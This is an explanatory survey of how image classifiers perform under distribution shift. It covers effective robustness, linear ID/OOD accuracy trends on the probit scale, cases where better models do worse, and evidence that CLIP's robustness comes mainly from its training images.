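The standard models ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and a line fit their accuracies well. Its r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that ImageNet accuracy accounts for, was 1.00 after rounding on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Newer architectures scored higher on the shifted sets, but only by about as much as their ImageNet accuracy predicted.

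Most methods designed for robustness left models close to the line on natural shifts, even when they helped a lot on synthetic ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attacks. Some single corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to changes of dataset.

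These correlations are probably a little too low, because part of the variation in effective robustness must be noise. Hardly any model was more than two points from the ImageNetV2 line, and a score on 10,000 images has a margin of error of up to one point. The effect sizes are more informative than the correlations, and methods that gave large gains on corrupted images gave almost none on ImageNetV2.

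ImageNet-R was an exception. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it, and one adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points. That network's relative robustness was 5.7 points, so adversarial training had also made it more accurate on the renditions. Robustness to synthetic shifts seems to carry over best where the natural shift removes the texture of real objects.

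It matters that Taori and colleagues correlated effective robustness and not plain accuracy. Any two shifted test sets will appear to agree if better models do better on both. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) deals with the same problem in language models by using partial correlations, which remove the effect of in-distribution (ID) accuracy. If r₁₂ is the correlation between scores on two out-of-distribution (OOD) sets, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the ID score, the partial correlation is

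(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Suppose model scores on the two OOD sets have a correlation of 0.85 with each other and 0.9 with scores on the ID set. The partial correlation between the OOD scores, controlling for ID scores, is (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.21. Nearly all of the apparent agreement between the OOD sets came from differences in the models' ID scores.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) applies this to model size. Larger versions of DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, lost less accuracy on the benchmark's shifted images, but with ID accuracy held fixed, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358. In this one family, the larger models were more robust only in the sense that they were better classifiers, and if anything they did slightly worse than their ID accuracy predicted.

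### More data, with mixed results

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains on ordinary dataset changes were small, as the figures below show for models more accurate than ResNet-50.

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images in 11,000 classes | 2.1 |
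| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 300 million images collected by Google | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.2 |

The EfficientNet lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, while the fitted line predicted a loss of 8.6. The ResNet-101 was trained on the same images but gained no robustness from them, so the number of images alone can't explain the difference. Taori and colleagues suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter. The comparison is hard to interpret because the two networks also differ in architecture and training method.

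In a direct test of the effect of data quantity, networks trained on between 1/32 and half of ImageNet's training images, or on subsets with fewer classes, were less accurate but had the same effective robustness. The test only covered datasets smaller than ImageNet, and more data may start to help only once a dataset is larger than ImageNet. CLIP, released a year after these 2020 models, lies far above the ImageNet line on several natural shifts.

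### Accuracy on the line

Rebuilt test sets differ so little from the originals that a regular relation between scores on the two may not be very surprising. Several of the same researchers therefore looked for linear relations under larger shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy against their in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

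The fitted line uses the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy). Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so a rise from 84% to 98% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 84%. Percentages can't follow a straight line indefinitely, because they stop at 0 and 100, whereas probit values have no limits.

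| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (the same classes, with images from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later satellite images, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
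| iWildCam only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The FMoW result is the most striking of these. Average accuracy on older images predicts the OOD score almost perfectly, even though that score is the accuracy in the worst region and the shift involves both time and geography.

The lines also held for very different kinds of model. Logistic regression, nearest neighbours and kernel machines, all much older than deep networks, were on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern networks. Miller and colleagues then separately varied model size and regularization strength, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on anything from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10's training images. These changes almost always moved models along the line rather than off it.

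Earlier theory gave no reason to expect this. It bounded the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

If the distance is 0.3, a model with 80% ID accuracy may have any OOD accuracy from 50% to 100%. The bound allows a wide band of results, but the models' results fell close to a line inside it.

An R² near 1 is easier to reach when the models differ widely in accuracy. If ID accuracies run from 20% to 80%, a line can account for nearly all the variation in accuracy under shift and still mispredict each model by a point or two. The line is therefore little help in choosing between two good models that are half a point apart.

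Pretraining shifted the line on some datasets but not others. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on FMoW or CIFAR-10 were more accurate both in and out of distribution, but stayed on the existing line. On iWildCam, they fell on a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned to handle changes in viewpoint from ImageNet's varied camera angles. That would help with a new camera trap but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

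A network trained on ImageNet can classify CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning if it chooses only among CIFAR-10's classes, all of which ImageNet covers. Because it has never trained on CIFAR-10, its training gives it no advantage on the original test images over a rebuilt set. When tested this way, ImageNet networks lost less accuracy on the rebuilt set than networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they still lost some. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the new images being harder for current methods regardless of training.

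### Deriving the line

Recht and colleagues give a simple model that produces a straight line on the probit scale. Every image has a difficulty t, and every classifier has a skill s. The probability that the classifier gets the image right is

Φ(s − t)

so it is 50% when skill equals difficulty and rises as skill increases. Difficulty varies between images according to a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

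The classifier's accuracy is the average of Φ(s − t) over all images. By the definition of Φ, Φ(s − t) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is at most s − t, which is the same as the probability that Z + t is at most s. Z and t are independent normal variables, so their sum is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. This gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale the Φ disappears. Call the probit accuracies on the old and new test sets z₁ and z₂:

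z₁ = (s − μ₁) / √(σ₁² + 1)

z₂ = (s − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The classifier has the same skill s on both sets. Solving the equation for z₁ gives s = μ₁ + z₁√(σ₁² + 1), and putting this into the equation for z₂ gives

z₂ = u × z₁ + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The slope u and the offset v depend only on the two test sets. Classifiers of every skill therefore lie on the same line.

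If both variances are 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average, the slope is 1 and the offset is −0.5/√2, or about −0.35. For a model with 80% accuracy on the original images, the probit value falls from 0.84 to 0.49 on the new ones, which gives an accuracy of Φ(0.49), or about 69%. For a model with 90% accuracy, it falls from 1.28 to 0.93, which gives about 82%.

The better classifier loses 8 points and the weaker one 11, although the images became harder by the same amount for both. If we plot the accuracies as percentages, the line through these two classifiers has a slope of about 1.4. Slopes above 1, like those Recht and colleagues found, can therefore arise even when the better models are no more robust. This is a good reason to fit β on the probit scale or the very similar logit scale, as Taori and colleagues did.

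Recht and colleagues do not claim that this explanation is the true one. Its main assumption is that all classifiers agree about which images are hard, and the fitted line can stop holding when they disagree. ImageNet-A violates this assumption by design, because its builders selected images that were hard for one particular network.

Miller and colleagues derive a line from a different assumption, about the direction of the shift. There are two classes, whose examples form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies the centre by α and the standard deviation by γ, and it also moves the centre by a distance β in a random direction. (This β is a number, not the baseline curve.) For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction, the probit accuracies satisfy

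|z₂ − (α/γ) × z₁| ≤ (β / γσ) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The right-hand side is the largest likely distance from a line with slope α/γ. It shrinks as d grows, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the one direction that the classifier uses. With 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, the distance is below 0.005 with 95% probability.

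The proof covers only linear classifiers and round clouds of data, but it suggests three cases in which the line should fail. Someone who knows the classifiers can choose a shift direction that lowers accuracy much more for some than for others, as an adversarial attack does. A model may land above the line if its pretraining data contains information about the direction of the shift. The line may also fail if the noise added by the shift has a different shape from the variation in the original data.

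### Noise with the wrong shape

Miller and colleagues could test the last of these with CIFAR-10-C. With fog, the models fall almost perfectly on a line, but with Gaussian noise the linear fit has an R² of only 0.44, one of the worst among the corruptions.

Neighbouring pixels in a natural image tend to have similar values, but Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, so it mainly disturbs fine detail. Yin and colleagues compared training methods and showed that networks with similar clean accuracy can differ greatly in how much they rely on that detail.

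Miller and colleagues therefore created noise with the same covariance as CIFAR-10's images, so it varied between pixels in the same pattern as the images. The same models then lay much closer to a line, with an R² of 0.93. This is unusually good support for such a simple theory, because the theory predicted the result before anyone had run the experiment. However, it doesn't explain why each corruption gave a straighter line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues do not know the reason.

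### Camelyon17

Model scores on the tumour images in Camelyon17 do not fall along a line. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the test hospital. Effective robustness means little here because there is no expected score to subtract from a model's accuracy on the test hospital.

Random variation between training runs does not fully explain the spread, which remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably but did not remove it, which fits the idea that models differ in how much they depend on stain colour.

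Another possible reason is that the dataset contains fewer independent examples than images, because each slide yields thousands of images. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by replacing distinct images with many altered copies of a few. Doing this to the test set increased the spread in OOD accuracy much more than doing it to the training set. A test set from a hospital with ten slides may therefore behave like a much smaller one, with accuracy depending more on chance.

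### When better models do worse

A line can also slope downwards. Suppose 90% of the training photographs of one animal show grass, 90% of the photographs of another show sand, and the shifted set swaps the backgrounds. A model that uses only the background scores 90% on ordinary images and 10% on shifted ones. A model that uses only the animal might score 80% on both. Among models that use both, those that rely more on the background will tend to do better on the ordinary test and worse on the shifted one.

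Wenzel and colleagues looked for falling lines, where models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy, in a large study and found none. Their datasets gave rising lines, vertical lines (equal ID accuracy, different OOD accuracy), flat lines (poor OOD accuracy for every model) or shapeless clouds. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that Wenzel and colleagues missed the falling lines because of the models they chose.

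One study started from ten networks that the builders of Camelyon17 had trained with different random seeds. It retrained only the last layer of each network, ten times, and kept a model after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among the models from any one network, OOD accuracy nearly always fell as ID accuracy rose.

The range of ID accuracies was narrow, so they also trained 24 classifiers at a time on the same frozen features, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the features in similar ways. The resulting models varied much more, and their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. This suggests that training past some point improves the fit to the training hospitals but worsens it for the new one.

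Teney and colleagues then repeated the plot using only the models trained for ten passes, pooled across all ten starting networks. A vertical line replaced the falling trends, as in the earlier study. The starting networks differ so much in OOD accuracy that pooling them hides the trend within each one.

They found that ID and OOD scores were inversely related to some extent on four of five other datasets, including Wild-Time's collection of preprint titles and waterbirds, in which the type of bird correlates with the type of background. Researchers often save a model after every pass through the training data and keep the version with the best ID score. On these two datasets, that version is not the one with the best OOD score.

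This is compatible with the lines that Miller and colleagues found. CIFAR-10 networks stay on their line throughout training, while Camelyon17 networks do not, so whether networks stay on a line depends on the shift. The results also do not offer an easy way to get a better model. Many of the classifiers that showed the pattern most clearly came from a method designed to produce unusual solutions, and identifying those with high OOD accuracy requires labelled OOD data.

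### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, work out a set of conditions that can reverse the relation. They consider a linear classifier, which gives each feature a weight and decides by the sign of the weighted sum. A few features carry the signal, and the rest are nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct label. The shift changes only the nuisance features. OOD error is then high if three conditions hold:

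- The classifier gives many nuisance features weights that are not close to zero.
- The average shift pushes the weighted sum towards the wrong answer.
- Many examples are close enough to the decision boundary for this push to move them across it.

Suppose 100 nuisance features each have a weight of 0.02 and the shift lowers each of them by 0.5 on average. The weighted sum then falls by 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 on average. An example with a sum of 0.8 was correctly classified as positive before the shift, but its sum is now typically about −0.2, so it is misclassified. If only 25 nuisance features had this weight, the sum would fall by 0.25 and the example would usually still be classified correctly.

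Wrong labels in the training data are one reason a classifier would use nuisance features. The signal doesn't predict the wrong labels, so a classifier that fits every training example has to use the nuisance features to memorise them. A larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, enlarging a training set that contained wrong labels raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

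Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on two modified image datasets. The first was handwritten digits whose colour partly predicts the label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. The second was a version of FMoW in which the region of the world partly predicts the category, and they trained more than 400 networks on it.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
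|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Complete | Positive |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Complete | Negative |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Incomplete, for example because training stopped early | Positive but weaker |

Stopping early helps because the network has not yet memorised the wrong labels. The experiment shows that label noise can turn a rising line into a falling one, but it doesn't show how often this happens. A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, and Sanyal and colleagues added the link between region and category themselves. On the ordinary FMoW data, Miller and colleagues found a nearly straight rising line.

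Misleading cues without added noise did not reverse the relation in these experiments. But Teney and colleagues found falling trends without adding noise, so wrong labels can produce an inverse relation, though they are not necessary.

### Which models and which images

Effective robustness is relative to the models used to fit the baseline. On iWildCam, networks trained from scratch fall on one line and networks pretrained on ImageNet fall on another, so a pretrained network can be well off the first line but exactly on the second. Anyone who claims that a model is "above the line" should therefore specify which models were used to fit that line.

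The choice of test images matters in the same way. Suppose a shifted set has 1,000 images, and a cue that works on the ordinary data gives the wrong answer in 200 of them. Two imaginary models might score as follows, in percent.

| Model | Ordinary test | 800 shifted images | 200 shifted images with the misleading cue | All 1,000 shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 80 | 70 | 60 | 68 |
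| Stronger | 90 | 82 | 45 | 75 |

The stronger model gains 7 points overall and looks better under the shift, but it is 15 points worse on the 200 images, which cannot be seen in the total.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of this kind in real benchmarks. They trained thousands of models on ID data and used an algorithm, OODSelect, to search the OOD data for examples that the models with the highest ID accuracy tended to get wrong. The subsets were semantically coherent, meaning that their images shared recognisable content. An earlier example is CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of CIFAR images on which classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy do worse.

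A search over thousands of images will find some subset with a falling line even if the pattern is pure chance. A subset is stronger evidence if the pattern also holds for models that weren't used in the search, and if its images share something that explains the errors. Images that are simply hard are another complication, and according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated out the examples with the worst errors. The preprint's abstract says that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of pooling different kinds of examples, while the NeurIPS version says only that it "can be" one. The weaker wording is safer, because the line can fail on a subset and still hold for the whole set.

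*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* further argues that if higher ID accuracy always brings higher OOD accuracy on a benchmark, its shift probably doesn't turn any useful cue into a harmful one. Such a benchmark is a poor test of methods meant to stop models from using unreliable cues, and ordinary training will perform best on it. This could partly explain the disappointing results of such methods on WILDS datasets such as FMoW. It does not explain the results on Camelyon17, where ordinary training beat CORAL, IRM and group DRO even though ID and OOD accuracy do not fall on a line.

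## Why models pretrained on web data do better under shift

Almost every model trained on ImageNet stays close to the fitted line, whatever its design. OpenAI's CLIP was among the first models to score far above it on several natural shifts at once. In later experiments, most of the gain came from the images CLIP trained on. On drawings, much of the gain seems to come from training on other drawings.

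### Learning from captions

ImageNet's organisers needed over 25,000 workers to label 14 million images. CLIP doesn't need such labels, because it learns from 400 million images and the text that accompanies them on the web. Given an image, the model is trained to pick the text that belongs to it from 32,768 randomly sampled pieces of text, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's post introducing the model.

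Let s(i, j) be the similarity between the vectors for image i and text j, multiplied by a constant that the model also learns. The model's probability that text j belongs to image i is

P(j | i) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, k))

where the sum runs over all the texts k on offer. The loss is −log P for the true text, plus a matching term for finding the right image for each text. If there were only three texts, with scores of 3 for the true one and 1 and 0 for the others, P would be 20.1 / 23.8, or about 84%. Training raises the scores of true pairs relative to false ones, hence the name "contrastive" loss.

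Zero-shot classification is the same task, with one phrase for each class in place of the captions.

### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

OpenAI compared a large zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet, so their scores on the shifted sets can be compared without a fitted line.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
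|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

The gain is smallest on ImageNetV2, whose photographs are the most like ImageNet's. Recht and colleagues' linear fit predicts that a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet will get 64.4% on ImageNetV2. ResNet-101 gets almost exactly that, while CLIP scores nearly 6 points higher, so its accuracy drops by about half the usual amount.

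The gain on ImageNet-A overstates CLIP's advantage. The set was built from photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same network, was bound to do badly. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, chosen to be hard to confuse, so CLIP's 88.9% doesn't mean it recognises renditions better than photographs. Even so, gains of 35 to 51 points on drawings and other renditions are far larger than any that training methods had achieved on ImageNet data.

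OpenAI suggested that ordinary models "cheat", like a student who studies only past exam papers. To test this, its researchers fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other datasets did not improve. Some of what a model learns from ImageNet's training set is therefore useful only on ImageNet, and a zero-shot model does not learn it. This difference would raise CLIP's effective robustness on every shift, but it does not explain why the gain is about nine times as large on renditions as on ImageNetV2.

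### Five possible causes

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five of the ways CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss.

Taori, Miller and their colleagues found that training on only part of a dataset does not change effective robustness. This is evidence against the number of images as the explanation for CLIP's robustness, although their experiments used far fewer than CLIP's 400 million images.

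To test the effect of text, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs come from Flickr, and an old release of the dataset lists their web addresses. The researchers used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. In 94% of cases, the text contains the name of the image's class.

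They then trained the same ResNet-50 image encoder on these images in two ways, once with captions and a contrastive loss and once with class labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text encoder OpenAI had trained on its 400 million pairs raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

One weakness of this experiment is that the caption-trained models were inaccurate. The best reached 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, which could be too low to reveal a real advantage. But replacing each caption with a phrase such as "a photo of a payphone" raised accuracy to 50.5%, slightly above the 48.7% of the model trained on labels, and robustness still did not improve.

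A second experiment worked from the other direction. YFCC-15M is a collection of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions, and CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues tried to get the same robustness with almost no use of language:

1. They took a network pretrained on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same picture.
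2. They searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and kept the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one.
3. They fine-tuned the network on these images as an ordinary classifier.

This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Captions still supplied the labels, but the network never processed a sentence, so training on language is not necessary for the gain.

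ImageNet and YFCC-15M both draw heavily on Flickr, so the website can't explain why models trained on them perform differently under shift. A more likely explanation is how the images were selected. ImageNet's workers kept pictures that showed a listed object, while the filter for YFCC-15M required only English text.

The last two candidates, the prompts and the loss, are easier to dismiss. In over a hundred experiments with different prompts, including random words around the class name, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Random guessing has the same effect. Suppose a model on the ImageNetV2 line scores 80% on ImageNet and 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it guesses at random on a quarter of all images, its scores fall to about 60% and 51.5%. On the line, a model with 60% on ImageNet would score 46.4% on ImageNetV2, so effective robustness has risen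 from 0 to about 5 points, although the model is now worse on both sets. Networks pretrained on ImageNet with contrastive and related methods had little or no effective robustness, which is evidence against the loss as the explanation.

The remaining explanation is the kind of images in the training data, and results in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* support it. Two CLIP models of the same design, one trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs and one on LAION's, both score about 63% on ImageNet. The LAION model scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 10 points lower on ImageNet-A. Since the two datasets are about the same size, these differences probably come from their contents.

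Fang and colleagues call the helpful training data "more diverse". Their experiments show that the source of the images matters, but they never varied diversity on its own. The web images might help because they are varied, or because some of them look like the test sets.

### Removing the closest images

Models pretrained on web data may do better under shift because their training data includes near-copies of test images. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images have near-copies in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of sketches correctly when its training data contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate. This correlation doesn't prove much, because common objects may be both easier to recognise and drawn more often.

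The researchers therefore retrained CLIP without the suspicious images. They started with a de-duplicated version of LAION, which has about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. This left the web data no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. The scores are accuracies in percent.

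| Images removed from training | Number removed | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 45.1 |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

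Removing the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that set by 5.4 points, a relative loss of 10.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP still led by about 30 points. On ImageNet-R, the relative loss was under 5%. Near-copies of the test images thus explain only a small part of CLIP's success.

### Training on photographs only

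But many drawings remained after the pruning. A sketch of a dog was kept if it was less similar to the test sketches than the closest ImageNet photograph was, and most drawings of things outside the test set were also kept. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later counted at least 11 million renditions in the pruned data.

Their second study removed all renditions from the training data. They used their classifier, which tells photographs from renditions, to assemble LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million images that are almost certainly photographs, and trained CLIP on it from scratch. They compared this model with models trained on equally many images that included renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, since some of the rendition sets contained photographs and vice versa. The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, over five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions. The renditions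 come from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet, which contains the same kinds of object in several styles.

| Training data (57 million images each) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

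Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The strict classifier also excluded many ambiguous images, such as collages, and their absence might have caused the drop. In the last two rows, replacing some of the photographs with clear renditions restored the lost accuracy, so the missing renditions are enough to explain the drop.

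Training on more photographs would probably not have helped much. On most rendition sets, the photograph-only models were about 40% as accurate as models trained on random LAION images, and this ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. OpenAI's dataset is seven times the size of the larger of these, so applying the result to it is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

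The two studies are compatible because they removed different images from the training data. A model trained on millions of drawings can recognise a new drawing of a dog without having seen a near-copy of it, but a model trained on no drawings mostly can't. Neither study shows whether CLIP could combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog, because neither removed the sketches of dogs while keeping those of other animals.

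The large gains on renditions in OpenAI's comparison come only partly from generalising to something new. OpenAI reported that zero-shot CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a simple test set on which people score 99.75%, and gave this as an example of poor performance on images that its training data did not cover.

This explanation doesn't work for other shifts. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, CLIP trained only on photographs was as robust across ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, taken together, as CLIP trained on all of LAION. Drawings therefore don't explain those gains, and removing near-copies hardly affected them either. A wide range of ordinary photographs may be enough to produce the gains, but nobody in these studies isolated the property responsible.

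### A second reference test

Effective robustness compares accuracy on a shifted set with accuracy on ImageNet, which favours models that did not train on ImageNet. Suppose an ImageNet-trained model scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on a test set of web images, a web-trained model scores 50% and 70%, and both score 45% on a shifted set. The web-trained model drops 5 points from its ImageNet score, and the ImageNet-trained model drops 25. Comparing with their scores on the web images instead reverses these figures.

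Shi, Carlini and colleagues found this reversal in practice in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023). CLIP models trained on YFCC were mostly above the ImageNet models when they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, but mostly below them when they plotted it against accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

Their solution is to use both reference sets. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on images from the other training source, the expected accuracy on the shifted set is given by

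logit β(x, y) = a × logit(x) + b × logit(y) + c

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and a, b and c come from a regression over many models. This replaces the line with a plane. Effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus the expected one.

| | Reference: ImageNet only | Reference: both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Average effective robustness, LAION models | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |
| Average effective robustness, YFCC models | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
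| Fit on ImageNet-R, ImageNet and LAION models (R²) | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| Fit on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet and LAION models (R²) | 0.281 | 0.937 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. Adding a second variable to their regression improves the fit impressively, especially on the two rendition sets, where ImageNet accuracy alone predicts almost nothing. But the low average robustness of each group is less surprising than it looks, because the regression included the LAION and YFCC models being evaluated, and a second variable that separates models by training source will naturally bring each group's average close to zero.

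Applying the plane to models that were not used to fit it is a fairer test. For OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R it fell from 39.8 to 7.5, which is still a noticeable gain.

Despite this result, CLIP still classifies far more drawings correctly than an ImageNet model does, which is what matters to someone who has drawings to sort. LAION also contains many renditions, so a test set taken from it presumably contains some too. Holding accuracy on that set constant therefore removes part of the ability that the rendition sets measure. This agrees with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that the ability comes from the training data.

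The method has limits as well. The web images had no labels, so Shi and colleagues created them by matching captions to class names. Applying the method properly also requires knowing what each model was trained on, which rules out models with private training data, including OpenAI's CLIP. And Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted set, which is doubtful for a web collection that includes sketches.

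### Shortcuts of CLIP's own

Researchers designed the standard shifted sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and a model trained on captions may have others. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal in 2024 to look for these other weaknesses. It sorts animal photographs into those with a common background, such as polar bears on snow, and those with an uncommon one, such as polar bears on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP did reasonably well on the common backgrounds and much worse on the uncommon ones, which suggests that it relies partly on the surroundings.

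*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that the photographs are unedited, so the drop can't come from badly pasted animals. But the two groups may differ in more than background. A bear on grass may also be further away, in another pose or in different light. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues cut out the animals with a segmentation model, which divides a picture into separate objects, and classified them on their own. This raised accuracy on CounterAnimal and on the four other datasets with misleading backgrounds that they tested. The improvement suggests that backgrounds do cause errors, but one version of the method also enlarges the cut-out animal, which could help by itself.

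Test sets that show the same objects in different places give cleaner evidence. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, which shows birds against different backgrounds.

| | Against water (%) | Against land (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Landbirds | 90.5 | 99.1 |

CLIP is less accurate on both kinds of bird when the background is wrong, and its accuracy on waterbirds falls by 18 points. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tests whether CLIP can tell spiders from crabs, and its accuracy on spiders against a beach background was only about 42%. Guessing would give 50%, so the beach must often have led CLIP to answer "crab". *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) introduces a larger test of this type, with 33 classes that each appear against the same range of generated backgrounds, including snow, forest, desert and rooms.

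Removing a misleading background can help a great deal. Rubinstein and colleagues used SigLIP, a newer image and text model, to classify cut-out objects and reached 78.5% on the part of ImageNet-D that tests unusual backgrounds. LLaVA 1.5, a chatbot that accepts images, scored 73.3%. However, one of their two methods for choosing which object to classify uses the correct label, which a deployed system would not have. They use it to measure what good object selection could achieve, and finding the right object without the label remains difficult.

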